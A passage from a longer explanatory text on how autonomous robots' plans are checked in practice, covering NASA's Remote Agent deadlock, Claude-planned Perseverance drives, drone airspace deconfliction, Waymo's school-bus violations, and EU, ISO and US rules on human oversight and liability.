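Experiments on checkers and reviewers mostly use plans that researchers selected or wrote. A robot in service meets situations that nobody chose, so its record can show whether the checks work outside the laboratory. These records are uneven because companies and agencies decide what to count and publish, and a failure that hurts nobody may go unnoticed unless a camera records it.

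### Remote Agent's deadlock in space

In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent control the spacecraft Deep Space 1. Operators on Earth gave it goals. An onboard planner turned the goals into a plan, a program called the Executive carried out the plan, and a third program diagnosed faults. People were on the loop, meaning the ground team could switch off the whole experiment with a single command.

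*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how NASA researchers applied a model checker to parts of the Executive, first in 1997 and again just after the flight. In 1997 they used SPIN, the same model checker as *As You Wish*. They spent 12 person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, then about a week checking it. They found five errors. One only wasted time, but the other four could occur when tasks running side by side interrupted each other at an unlucky moment. The Executive's programmers said that testing would probably have missed them.

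One of the four was in a task that watched for changes on the spacecraft. The task checked whether anything had changed and, if not, went to sleep until the next change woke it. If a change arrived after the check but before the task fell asleep, the task went to sleep anyway and did not respond to it.

Remote Agent took control on a Monday at 11:04 in the morning, Pacific time. By seven the next morning it had met 70 percent of its objectives, but then it failed to shut down the ion engine on schedule, as SpaceDaily reported. The Executive had stopped issuing commands because two of its tasks were each waiting for the other:

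1. The first task checked for a new signal from the second and found none.
2. The second task sent its signal.
3. The first task, which had already finished checking, went to sleep to wait for a signal.
4. The second task waited for a reply, which the first task would send only after waking up.

This is the 1997 error in a different part of the program. The remedy is again to prevent any interruption between the check and the sleep.

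More than 300 hours of testing on the ground had not produced the deadlock. By the 3/*n* rule, the rate could still be as high as about one deadlock per 100 hours, which would give a 20-hour run an almost one-in-five chance of deadlock. This bound assumes that tasks interrupt each other in flight as they do on the ground, but Havelund and colleagues report that the testers had not anticipated the conditions that arose in flight.

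After the failure, the researchers tested whether a model checker could have caught the error. One group read the code and extracted about 700 suspicious lines. A second group, given no hint about where the error was, modeled those lines and found the deadlock less than two days after the exercise began.

This is good evidence that a model checker can find an error that testing misses, but weaker evidence that it would have found this one before launch. The researchers knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the Executive, and members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997. Before the flight, someone would have had to choose those 700 lines without these clues. Nobody tried, partly because the 1997 project was meant to evaluate the technique and partly because programmers wrote the faulty code after that project ended.

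As this failure shows, the Executive can hang while carrying out a good plan. A proof about the plan normally assumes that the program running it will carry out each step, so that program needs its own checks.

People on the ground found the cause by late Tuesday afternoon and designed a six-hour scenario, which met the remaining 30 percent of the objectives on Friday. They also wrote a correction, but the mission team chose not to send it because it had had little testing and the deadlock was very unlikely to happen again. Remote Agent therefore completed its experiment with the known error still in place.

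### Two drives on Mars

Deep Space 1's operators could intervene during the experiment, but a Mars rover's drivers cannot steer it in real time because a signal takes about twenty minutes to arrive and a picture of the result takes another twenty to return. People therefore have to check a drive before it starts, and the rover has to deal with surprises by itself.

For 28 years, human drivers planned Mars rover routes by placing waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. Anthropic's model Claude placed them instead for two of the Perseverance rover's drives, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the rover for NASA. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December.

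Claude used orbital photographs and slope data to identify features such as boulder fields and sand ripples. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, it built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

The plan then went through three checks:

| Check | When | Information it used |
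|---|---|---|
| Simulation of the rover, with over 500,000 variables | Before sending | The commands and a model of the rover and its route |
| Review by JPL's engineers | Before sending | The plan and ground-level photographs |
| AutoNav, the rover's own navigation | During the drive | What the rover could see from where it was |

The engineers made only minor changes. The drivers divided the route more precisely where it went through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides, because ground-level photographs, which Claude had not received, showed the ripples more clearly. Sand can end a mission; in 2009 the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out.

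Whether the simulation could have caught the problem depends on its model of the ground. JPL says the check ensured that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software, and Anthropic adds that it projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards. Such a simulation can detect an invalid command, a slope that is too steep on the map, or a path through a mapped boulder. It can detect a risk from sand only if its terrain model puts the ripples in the right place and predicts how the wheels will behave in them. The simulation tracked 500,000 variables, but a simulation can track every motor on the rover and still misplace the edge of a ripple by half a metre.

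The engineers contributed here mainly because they had photographs that Claude had not seen. With the same photographs, Claude might have drawn the same line through the corridor. Giving them to the planner would be an obvious improvement, but the rover can photograph only the ground visible from where it stands. On a long drive, the last part of the route may appear only in orbital images. AutoNav can steer around obstacles there as the rover reaches them, but it cannot plan far ahead.

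The two successful drives are weak evidence about Claude's unedited plans. The rover followed the corrected route, so nobody knows whether the original would have failed, or whether AutoNav would have prevented the failure. Neither JPL nor Anthropic reports how many errors the simulation found or how many changes the engineers made. Even if both unedited plans would have worked, two successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78 percent. The engineers also estimate that Claude will halve route-planning time, but this is a forecast reported by Anthropic, which sells the model.

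Experts can easily review each plan for a mission that drives its only rover every few days, but not for a business that sends out hundreds of cheap machines a day.

### How delivery drones avoid one another

Delivery drones from different companies can fly over the same suburb, and their plans must not bring two of them to the same place at the same time. Software now settles this before take-off, with no person approving each flight. Wing and Zipline, two drone delivery companies, began sharing airspace near Dallas in this way after the US aviation regulator authorised it in 2024. The procedure follows a standard from ASTM International, an organisation that publishes technical standards:

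1. The operator's software divides the planned route into blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time. The drone must stay inside each block while it is active.
2. The software asks a shared directory which other operators have plans nearby.
3. It gets the details from those operators' software and looks for overlapping blocks.
4. If two blocks overlap, it changes the route, height or departure time and checks again.
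5. If no blocks overlap, it registers the plan, and the drone may take off.

For box-shaped blocks, the test in step 3 is simple arithmetic. Two intervals overlap if each begins before the other ends, and two blocks conflict only if they overlap in length, width, height and time. Suppose one drone has reserved the air above a street between 60 and 80 metres up, from 10:02 to 10:05. Another wants to cross the same street between 70 and 90 metres up, from 10:04 to 10:06. The two blocks overlap between 70 and 80 metres from 10:04 to 10:05. The second drone can avoid the conflict by leaving a minute later or flying ten metres higher.

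Two operators could check the same airspace at the same moment, both find it free, and both register a plan, which is the same mistake that stopped Remote Agent. To prevent this, the directory accepts a plan only if the operator shows that it has seen the latest version of every plan nearby. The directory refuses whichever operator registers second, and that operator has to check again.

Few problems suit automatic verification better than checking drone flight plans for conflicts. All the operators describe the airspace in the same coordinates. The requirement is exact, so nobody has to interpret a word like "near". The user's intention doesn't matter to the check either, because two drones must not collide whatever they are carrying. If the software can't find a safe plan or loses its connection, the drone can stay on the ground and the delivery will be late. A person would add little,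 since comparing hundreds of blocks of airspace in four dimensions is tedious work that computers do almost instantly.

The check covers only what operators register, so it does not detect birds, hobbyists' drones, or helicopters whose pilots do not share a flight plan. It also depends on each drone staying in its blocks. Strong wind can push a drone out, so the operator's software monitors the flight and warns the other operators if the drone strays.

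Buildings and other obstacles need a separate check. In October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones failed in the same way, hitting the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Comparing the drones' plans with each other could not have prevented this, because that only detects conflicts between flights. Like the floor machine in the hospital corridor, the crane was a temporary object that a plan has to take into account.

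A lack of collisions between drones is also hard to interpret. If two companies' routes rarely cross, their drones would have few collisions even without any check. A more useful record would include how many conflicts the software found and missed, and how often drones left their blocks.

### A correct stop and a wrong answer

Driverless cars lack the advantages of the drone problem because they share the road with people who register no plans, and stopping can be dangerous. Waymo's cars revise their plans continuously, without anyone approving them. When a car's software is uncertain about a scene, it can request help from a remote assistant, who gives information or advice but does not steer. KnowNo also acts without human help until it is uncertain.

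*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a case in which the person gave the wrong answer. The NTSB investigates accidents but does not regulate companies. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a five-lane street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires.

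The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove on past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

The car would have obeyed the law if it had stayed where it was. It broke the law because it asked for help and received a wrong answer. This can happen whenever the person's answer can let the robot proceed as well as make it wait. The *q* · *h* term in the bound for robots that ask for help covers such wrong answers. Automation bias does not obviously explain this one, since the question did not propose an answer for the assistant to accept.

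Human drivers also passed the bus that morning. Of the six vehicles that passed it, three were passenger vehicles that did so soon after the Waymo car stopped, another passed before the assistant replied, and one followed the Waymo car. The incident is evidence against assuming that a human answer is correct, but it does not show that Waymo's cars are worse than other traffic.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, uses the incident to question the claim, made by all seven companies it surveyed, that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo had written that its system can reject an assistant's suggestion, but the system did not do so in Austin. The system may have been less sure than the assistant that the signals were active, or its designers may have given the human answer too much weight. The NTSB's preliminary report does not establish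 which explanation is correct.

Markey's office also asks whether a slow connection gave the assistant an outdated view, and whether the assistant held a US driving licence. Neither seems likely to explain the mistake. Waymo reports an average delay of 150 milliseconds for its assistants in the United States, and the bus kept its stop arms out for the whole exchange. Half of Waymo's assistants work overseas and need only a local licence, but this one was in Michigan. Investigators would learn more from the images the assistant saw, how long the assistant looked at them, and how often other assistants get the same question wrong.

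One remedy would be to make it harder to release a car than to hold it. If the car's own sensors detect a possible stop arm, a single "No" need not be enough to release it, and the car could send the question to a second person or wait until the bus moves. The second person would have to answer without seeing the first answer, or their mistakes could be correlated. Some cars would hold up traffic needlessly for a minute or so, but a mistaken release could kill a child.

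All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars ask for help, so outsiders cannot calculate the bound. Staffing levels give a rough upper limit on the rate of requests. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports about 70 Waymo assistants on duty for some 3,000 cars, or 43 cars each. If each answer took 30 seconds and the assistants never paused, cars could average at most about one request every 21 minutes, though the true rate could be far lower.

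The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. It opened the investigation in January 2026, and CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported then that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, so the final report may appear in early 2027.

### Software fixes for school buses

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months before that morning, mostly for a different reason. Waymo explains it in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator. The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It caused no known trouble around school buses until Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users will do. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped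 for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road.

Keeping out of a bus's way and improving predictions are both sensible, but together they produced a dangerous plan. A precise rule that a car must never pass an extended stop arm would take priority over being helpful. Waymo's fix did roughly this by ranking staying stopped for a school bus above moving out of another vehicle's way.

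The fix did not end the violations. These dates come from the recall report, from School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* and from FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The new prediction software reaches most of the fleet |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in all 3,067 affected cars |
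| 20 November | Austin's school district reports five violations since 5 November |
| Early December | Waymo tests two cars around seven parked school buses for four hours |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
| 11, 13 and 19 December | More violations in Austin |
| 12 January 2026 | The assistant wrongly answers "No" |

The November violations are weak evidence of whether the fix worked, because some cars did not receive it until the 17th. The December ones are harder to explain. The district also has videos from August, before most of the fleet had the new software, so the fault in the recall report may never have been the only one. Changing the car's priorities would not have corrected the assistant's answer in January. A car can pass a stopped school bus for several reasons, and fixing one leaves the others.

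In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the regulator found most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it. Austin has many recorded cases partly because all 519 of its school buses carry cameras. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that reports from Atlanta depend on someone seeing the car.

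### Are the cars worse than people around school buses?

Waymo says its cars perform better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, roughly calculated in early 2026 that they might commit ten times as many violations as human drivers. Deciding between these claims requires the number of violations per encounter for both groups, but Waymo says only that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week across the country, and Austin's cameras record the vehicles that pass illegally but not all those that stop.

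By mid-January, Waymo had 24 violations in Austin, out of more than 7,000 for all vehicles. A police official there told FOX 7 Austin that about 98 percent of people who received one citation did not receive a second in the same semester. Comparing error rates from these figures is unfair to Waymo, since its fleet drives all day and meets far more buses than a single commuter does. The figures are better suited to comparing what happens after a correction. A citation may change how one person drives, but the software in every Waymo car stays the same until engineers find the fault. Once they find it, they can correct the whole fleet within days, which a traffic court cannot do with human drivers.

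The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours until it had solved the problem, but Waymo refused. A pause would have been like grounding a drone when its software finds no safe plan, and Waymo would have lost about eight hours of service each school day.

### What an average over 270 million miles leaves out

Waymo has strong evidence that its cars are safe overall. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is the company's own analysis, but it covers far more driving than any test of a robot planner in the research literature.

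The injury-crash figure barely reflects how the cars behave around school buses, because none of the 24 violations in Austin caused an injury. In one incident the district documented, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street. The figure excludes this incident, although with a slightly different speed or position, the car could have injured or killed the student.

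Actual crashes of this kind would barely change the average either. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance, including one involving a stopped school bus. An 82 percent reduction leaves Waymo with 180 crashes. If its cars were ten times as likely as people to have the school bus crash, it would account for about 10 of the 180. Removing the fault entirely would leave 170 crashes, a reduction of 83 percent instead of 82. A company that watched only the average could miss the fault or give it low priority.

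Miles driven with earlier software are also poor evidence about a fault introduced by an update. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The software that caused the recall came out in August. Koopman argues that if the behaviour was new, those miles did not predict it.

The average is still the right figure for some decisions. For a city choosing between Waymo's cars and the human drivers they replace, 82 percent fewer injury crashes would outweigh a few dozen violations without a collision. But only a record of encounters with stopped school buses can show whether software can handle them without further safeguards.

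### Construction zones and the freeway ban

Waymo's freeway service also had a fault that recurred after a fix. The company paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software had failed to recognise construction zones and closed ramps in Arizona and California, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the cars returned to freeways in July.

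On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo says the construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

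The rule that a car must stay out of a closed lane is easy to write, but the closure is harder to recognise, since it may consist of a few cones and a truck that were not there an hour earlier. If the planner misses the closure, a checker that relies on the same model of the road will miss it too.

Three cars made the same mistake at one closure. Cars that run the same software and meet the same cones are likely to fail together, as did the two drones that hit one crane, whereas one human driver's lapse is usually weak evidence of what the next driver will do. A fleet's failures can therefore come in clusters, and repeated passes through one construction zone, like repeated hospital errands, add little evidence about other zones.

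The ban will last until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problem. The department has not published how many tests it requires, but by the 3/*n* rule, Waymo would need to handle about 3,000 different closures without a failure, all with the current software, to show that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000. Outside California, it can run some of these tests with specialists behind the wheel, who can brake if a car heads for the cones.

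## What laws and standards require of people

California's freeway ban applies to Waymo's whole fleet. The state could instead have required a person to approve each route, but laws rarely ask for that. Most rules for robots require someone who can intervene and a company that answers for design and testing:

| Rule | Approval of every plan | Person able to intervene | Responsibility for design and testing |
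|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No, but two people must confirm some biometric matches | Yes | Yes |
| EU Machinery Regulation | No | Yes, for autonomous mobile machinery "where relevant" | Yes |
| ISO 10218 and ISO 13482 | No | Yes, through stop controls | Yes |
| Proposed US drone rule, Part 108 | No | Yes | Yes |
| California law on driverless cars | No | Yes, a remote operator whom emergency services can reach | Yes |
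| US weapons directive 3000.09 | No | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Yes |

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's online copy of the text as amended in July 2026, requires that people can effectively oversee an AI system in use if the Act classes it as high-risk. Manufacturers must make it possible, "as appropriate and proportionate", for the people assigned to oversight to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

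A person with these powers is on the loop. Article 14 requires approval of individual outputs in only one case. If a system uses faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A security robot that recognised a face from a watch list could not start following that person based on the match alone. Police and border authorities can be exempt. Since the drafters wrote this duty for a single use, it is hard to read a general duty of approval into the rest of the article.

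The stop control must bring the system to "a halt in a safe state". Most wheeled robots can do this easily, but it is unclear whether a humanoid that falls over when it loses power would comply.

Article 14 also says that overseers must be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system, which it calls automation bias. This requirement is weak, because overseers can be aware of the bias and still not know which plan is wrong. The article sets no maximum miss rate and does not require anyone to test overseers with planted errors. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

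### Which robots count as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, hiring or the operation of critical infrastructure. A system can also be high-risk because it is a product that needs outside assessment under EU safety law, or a safety component of such a product.

In July 2026, the EU changed how its law treats robots and when the high-risk duties apply, through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, postpones those duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for products. They were postponed because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were not ready in time.

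Under the amendment, Article 14 also no longer applies directly to machinery, which includes most robots. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The Northern Ireland Assembly's explanatory memorandum, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, includes human oversight among these requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

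| Robot | Source of the oversight duty | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Security robot that identifies people by face | AI Act, as a listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Surgical robot with high-risk AI | AI Act, through medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Farm or hospital delivery robot with high-risk AI | New requirements in the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

People who use a robot privately at home have no duties as users under the AI Act, although its manufacturer may.

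Software that checks plans can be high-risk. The definition of a safety component in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers any component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A checker meant to stop dangerous plans fulfils a safety function. A planner could qualify because its failure might hurt someone, although SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that AI used only for efficiency or convenience generally does not. A company that replaces human confirmation with software may therefore have to meet safety requirements that did not apply when a person confirmed the plans.

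If a manufacturer sells even one unit of a surgical robot before August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Replacing the robot's language model might count as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation 2023/1230 applies from 20 January 2027. Industry representatives asked to delay its AI provisions by at least 24 months, according to IBF Solutions, but the July amendment left the date unchanged. For the first year and a half, robots may therefore have to meet the regulation's general safety rules without the additional requirements based on Article 14.

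The regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, allows a machine in automatic mode to start, restart or change its operating conditions "without intervention", provided this does not lead to a hazardous situation. Software may therefore check and approve a plan, then start the robot.

Autonomous mobile machinery, such as a farm robot, must have a supervisory function "where relevant". The regulation defines this as "remote non permanent surveillance", so the supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time. The machine must send an alert when something unforeseen or dangerous requires intervention. The supervisor can then stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position, but only if they can see the machine and its working area, directly or by camera, and the machine's protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is off.

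Farm machinery manufacturers seem to read "where relevant" as leaving some choice. *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, from their European association CEMA, describes "the possibility to have a supervisor".

The machine must also perform its safety functions by itself, even when it is following a supervisor's order. If a supervisor restarts a farm robot by mistake, the robot's obstacle detection should still stop it from hitting someone. Waymo's cars fall under other laws, but the same principle would have helped in Austin, where a remote assistant's wrong answer allowed a car that had correctly stopped to proceed.

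These provisions make sense because people are poor at watching for rare events. Under the regulation, designers must avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Where relevant, robots with self-evolving behaviour must also explain to operators what they are going to do and why. An operator can use that explanation to catch a mistake, but the robot doesn't have to wait for an answer before acting.

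An independent organisation, called a notified body, has to assess any safety component that uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Manufacturers of ordinary safety logic can often assess their own products if they follow recognised standards. A model checker with fixed rules could therefore reach the market more easily than a learned checker. It is debatable whether a language model that stopped learning before the robot went on sale counts as "self-evolving".

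### ISO standards for factory and care robots

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but a company that ignores them may have trouble defending its design in court. Taylor Wessing (2026) advises machine manufacturers to base risk assessments on current technical standards even before the EU publishes official standards for AI, and to consider the state of science and technology.

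ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots, with Part 1 for manufacturers and Part 2 for the companies that install them. When someone works close to a robot arm in manual mode, the arm moves slowly and only while that person holds an enabling switch. In automatic mode, fences, sensors, or limits on speed and force protect people. The installer has to assess the risks of the whole installation and confirm that its safety functions work, but nobody has to approve each plan.

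ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots and is a source for some of the ideas in SafeGate's hazard templates. It treats a wrong autonomous decision as a hazard for designers to control, like a battery fire or a sharp edge. Designers can make wrong decisions less likely or limit the resulting harm. Asking a person is one way to do this, but the standard does not require it for every plan.

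Both standards suit known hazards better than open-ended instructions, because an installer can measure how hard a robot arm pushes but cannot list every task a language model might plan.

### Drones and driverless cars

Under current US rules, a drone's remote pilot normally has to keep it in sight, and longer flights need special permission. dpa-AFX's *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026) reports that in November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) granted the company Skyways a waiver to fly an autonomous aircraft from Louisiana to an offshore platform.

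A proposed rule called Part 108 would make these flights routine, but it is not yet in force. Ryan (2026) reported on 3 December, in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, that the final version was still under federal review.

Part 108 would move responsibility from the individual pilot to the operating organisation, as AirData's *Part 108* explains. Under the FAA's August 2025 proposal, each operator would have an operations supervisor responsible for overall safety and flight coordinators who can intervene in flights. The proposal does not require either to approve each route.

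Software would check the drones' routes. Unmanned Airspace's *Parts 108 and 146* describes a mandatory connection to an automated data service provider. These providers look for conflicts between flight plans and monitor whether drones keep to them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* reports that a companion rule, Part 146, would put the providers under FAA oversight.

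Here the law would require an automatic check and have people oversee its provider. But operators may act as their own providers, and a company that checks its own flight plans has a commercial reason to approve them, so the FAA's supervision matters most in those cases.

States make most of the rules on driverless cars. Since July 2026, California's Assembly Bill 1777 has allowed police to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Each car must have a voice link between nearby emergency workers and a remote human operator. Companies must direct their cars away from an emergency area within two minutes of receiving an official request. A 2017 Texas law made the owner of the driving system the car's legal operator for traffic offences, whether or not anyone was inside.

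Neither law requires a person to approve routes. California's requires that emergency workers be able to reach somebody, but a remote operator can answer quickly and still make a mistake.

### Weapons

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, the 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't specify the level or require a person to approve every target. A commander who chooses where, when and against what kind of target to use a weapon might satisfy this requirement.

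The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes the Pentagon as expecting "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would shift the human from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

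Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the report, adds that a presidential memorandum in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, so the 2023 wording may no longer be current. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July for updating the definitions.

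Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva for more than a decade, but they have not agreed on what the human role should be or produced any binding rules.

### Do oversight duties protect anyone?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and concludes that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Green argues that such policies can make matters worse, because the promise of human oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar complaint about Article 14 of the Act.

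Green studied government decisions, not robots, but the experiments on people who check plans support the concern. Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all, then show evidence that its form of oversight works. A robot's owner could meet the second condition by testing whether reviewers catch planted bad plans before relying on those reviewers as a safeguard. Futurium's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* recommends better records, since a logged approval does not show what the reviewer saw or whether they could have intervened.

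*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame for an accident, despite having had little control over the failure that caused it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its manufacturer.

A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, partly fits this description. An Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. The driver had been looking at a phone, so the blame was at least partly deserved. But the National Transportation Safety Board also criticised Uber for doing too little about operators' known tendency to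 stop paying attention.

Even if people are not good at finding errors, defenders of oversight duties can argue that someone should have the authority to stop a robot when something happens that its designers did not foresee, and that an injured person should be able to find out who was in charge. They can also argue that a company should not be able to avoid responsibility by saying that the software made the decision.

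Green's objection is much stronger against compulsory approval than against a stop button. To reject a bad plan, a reviewer has to find an error before anything has gone wrong. A nurse who sees a robot leave a box in front of an emergency exit can recognise the danger without understanding the plan, but the stop button is only useful if somebody notices in time.

Legal responsibility for a robot accident should depend on what each party could control. Naming a supervisor gives an injured person someone to blame, but if that supervisor could not have prevented the accident, the company that could have prevented it has less reason to improve the robot.

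### Who pays when a farm plan injures someone?

Suppose a farmer in the EU buys a new robot in 2027 and asks it for the same 300-foot row of seeds as the farmer in *As You Wish*. The field is only 275 feet long in that direction, but the software approves the plan because it matches the instruction. The robot drives 25 feet past the edge of the field and hits a cyclist on a lane.

The cyclist's best claim is probably against the manufacturer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. The cyclist would have to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless.

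The Machinery Regulation would help to show a defect. A robot with self-evolving behaviour must not act "beyond its defined task and movement space", and the instructions for any autonomous mobile machine must state where it is meant to travel and work. Control systems must also prevent foreseeable human errors from leading to hazardous situations, and overestimating the length of a field is easy to foresee. If another company supplied the defective checker as a component, that company may also be liable.

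The farmer's legal position depends on what they did. Giving a wrong length seems a minor mistake if the manufacturer promised that the robot would stay inside the field. Drawing the boundary across the lane or switching off the obstacle detection would be much more serious. Whether the farmer was negligent depends on national law, because the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive in 2025.

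A remote supervisor may have had little chance to help. At one metre per second, the robot covers 25 feet in less than eight seconds. In that time, the supervisor would have had to notice the alert, find the right camera, understand the scene and press stop. Blaming them would create a moral crumple zone. If they had ignored an alarm for two minutes before the robot reached the edge, they would deserve more of the blame.

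The robot's records could help settle these questions. For robots with self-evolving behaviour, the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to enable recording of how safety software makes decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. But that record exists only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies, so the cyclist would have to ask a court to order disclosure under the Product Liability Directive.

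Human approval would not have changed the manufacturer's legal position much. If the farmer had read "plant 300 feet" and pressed "approve", the robot would still have been able to leave the field. Under the directive, a manufacturer is no less liable to the cyclist if someone else, such as the farmer, also contributed to the accident. If the robot had hit the farmer instead, a court could reduce the compensation because of the farmer's own mistake.
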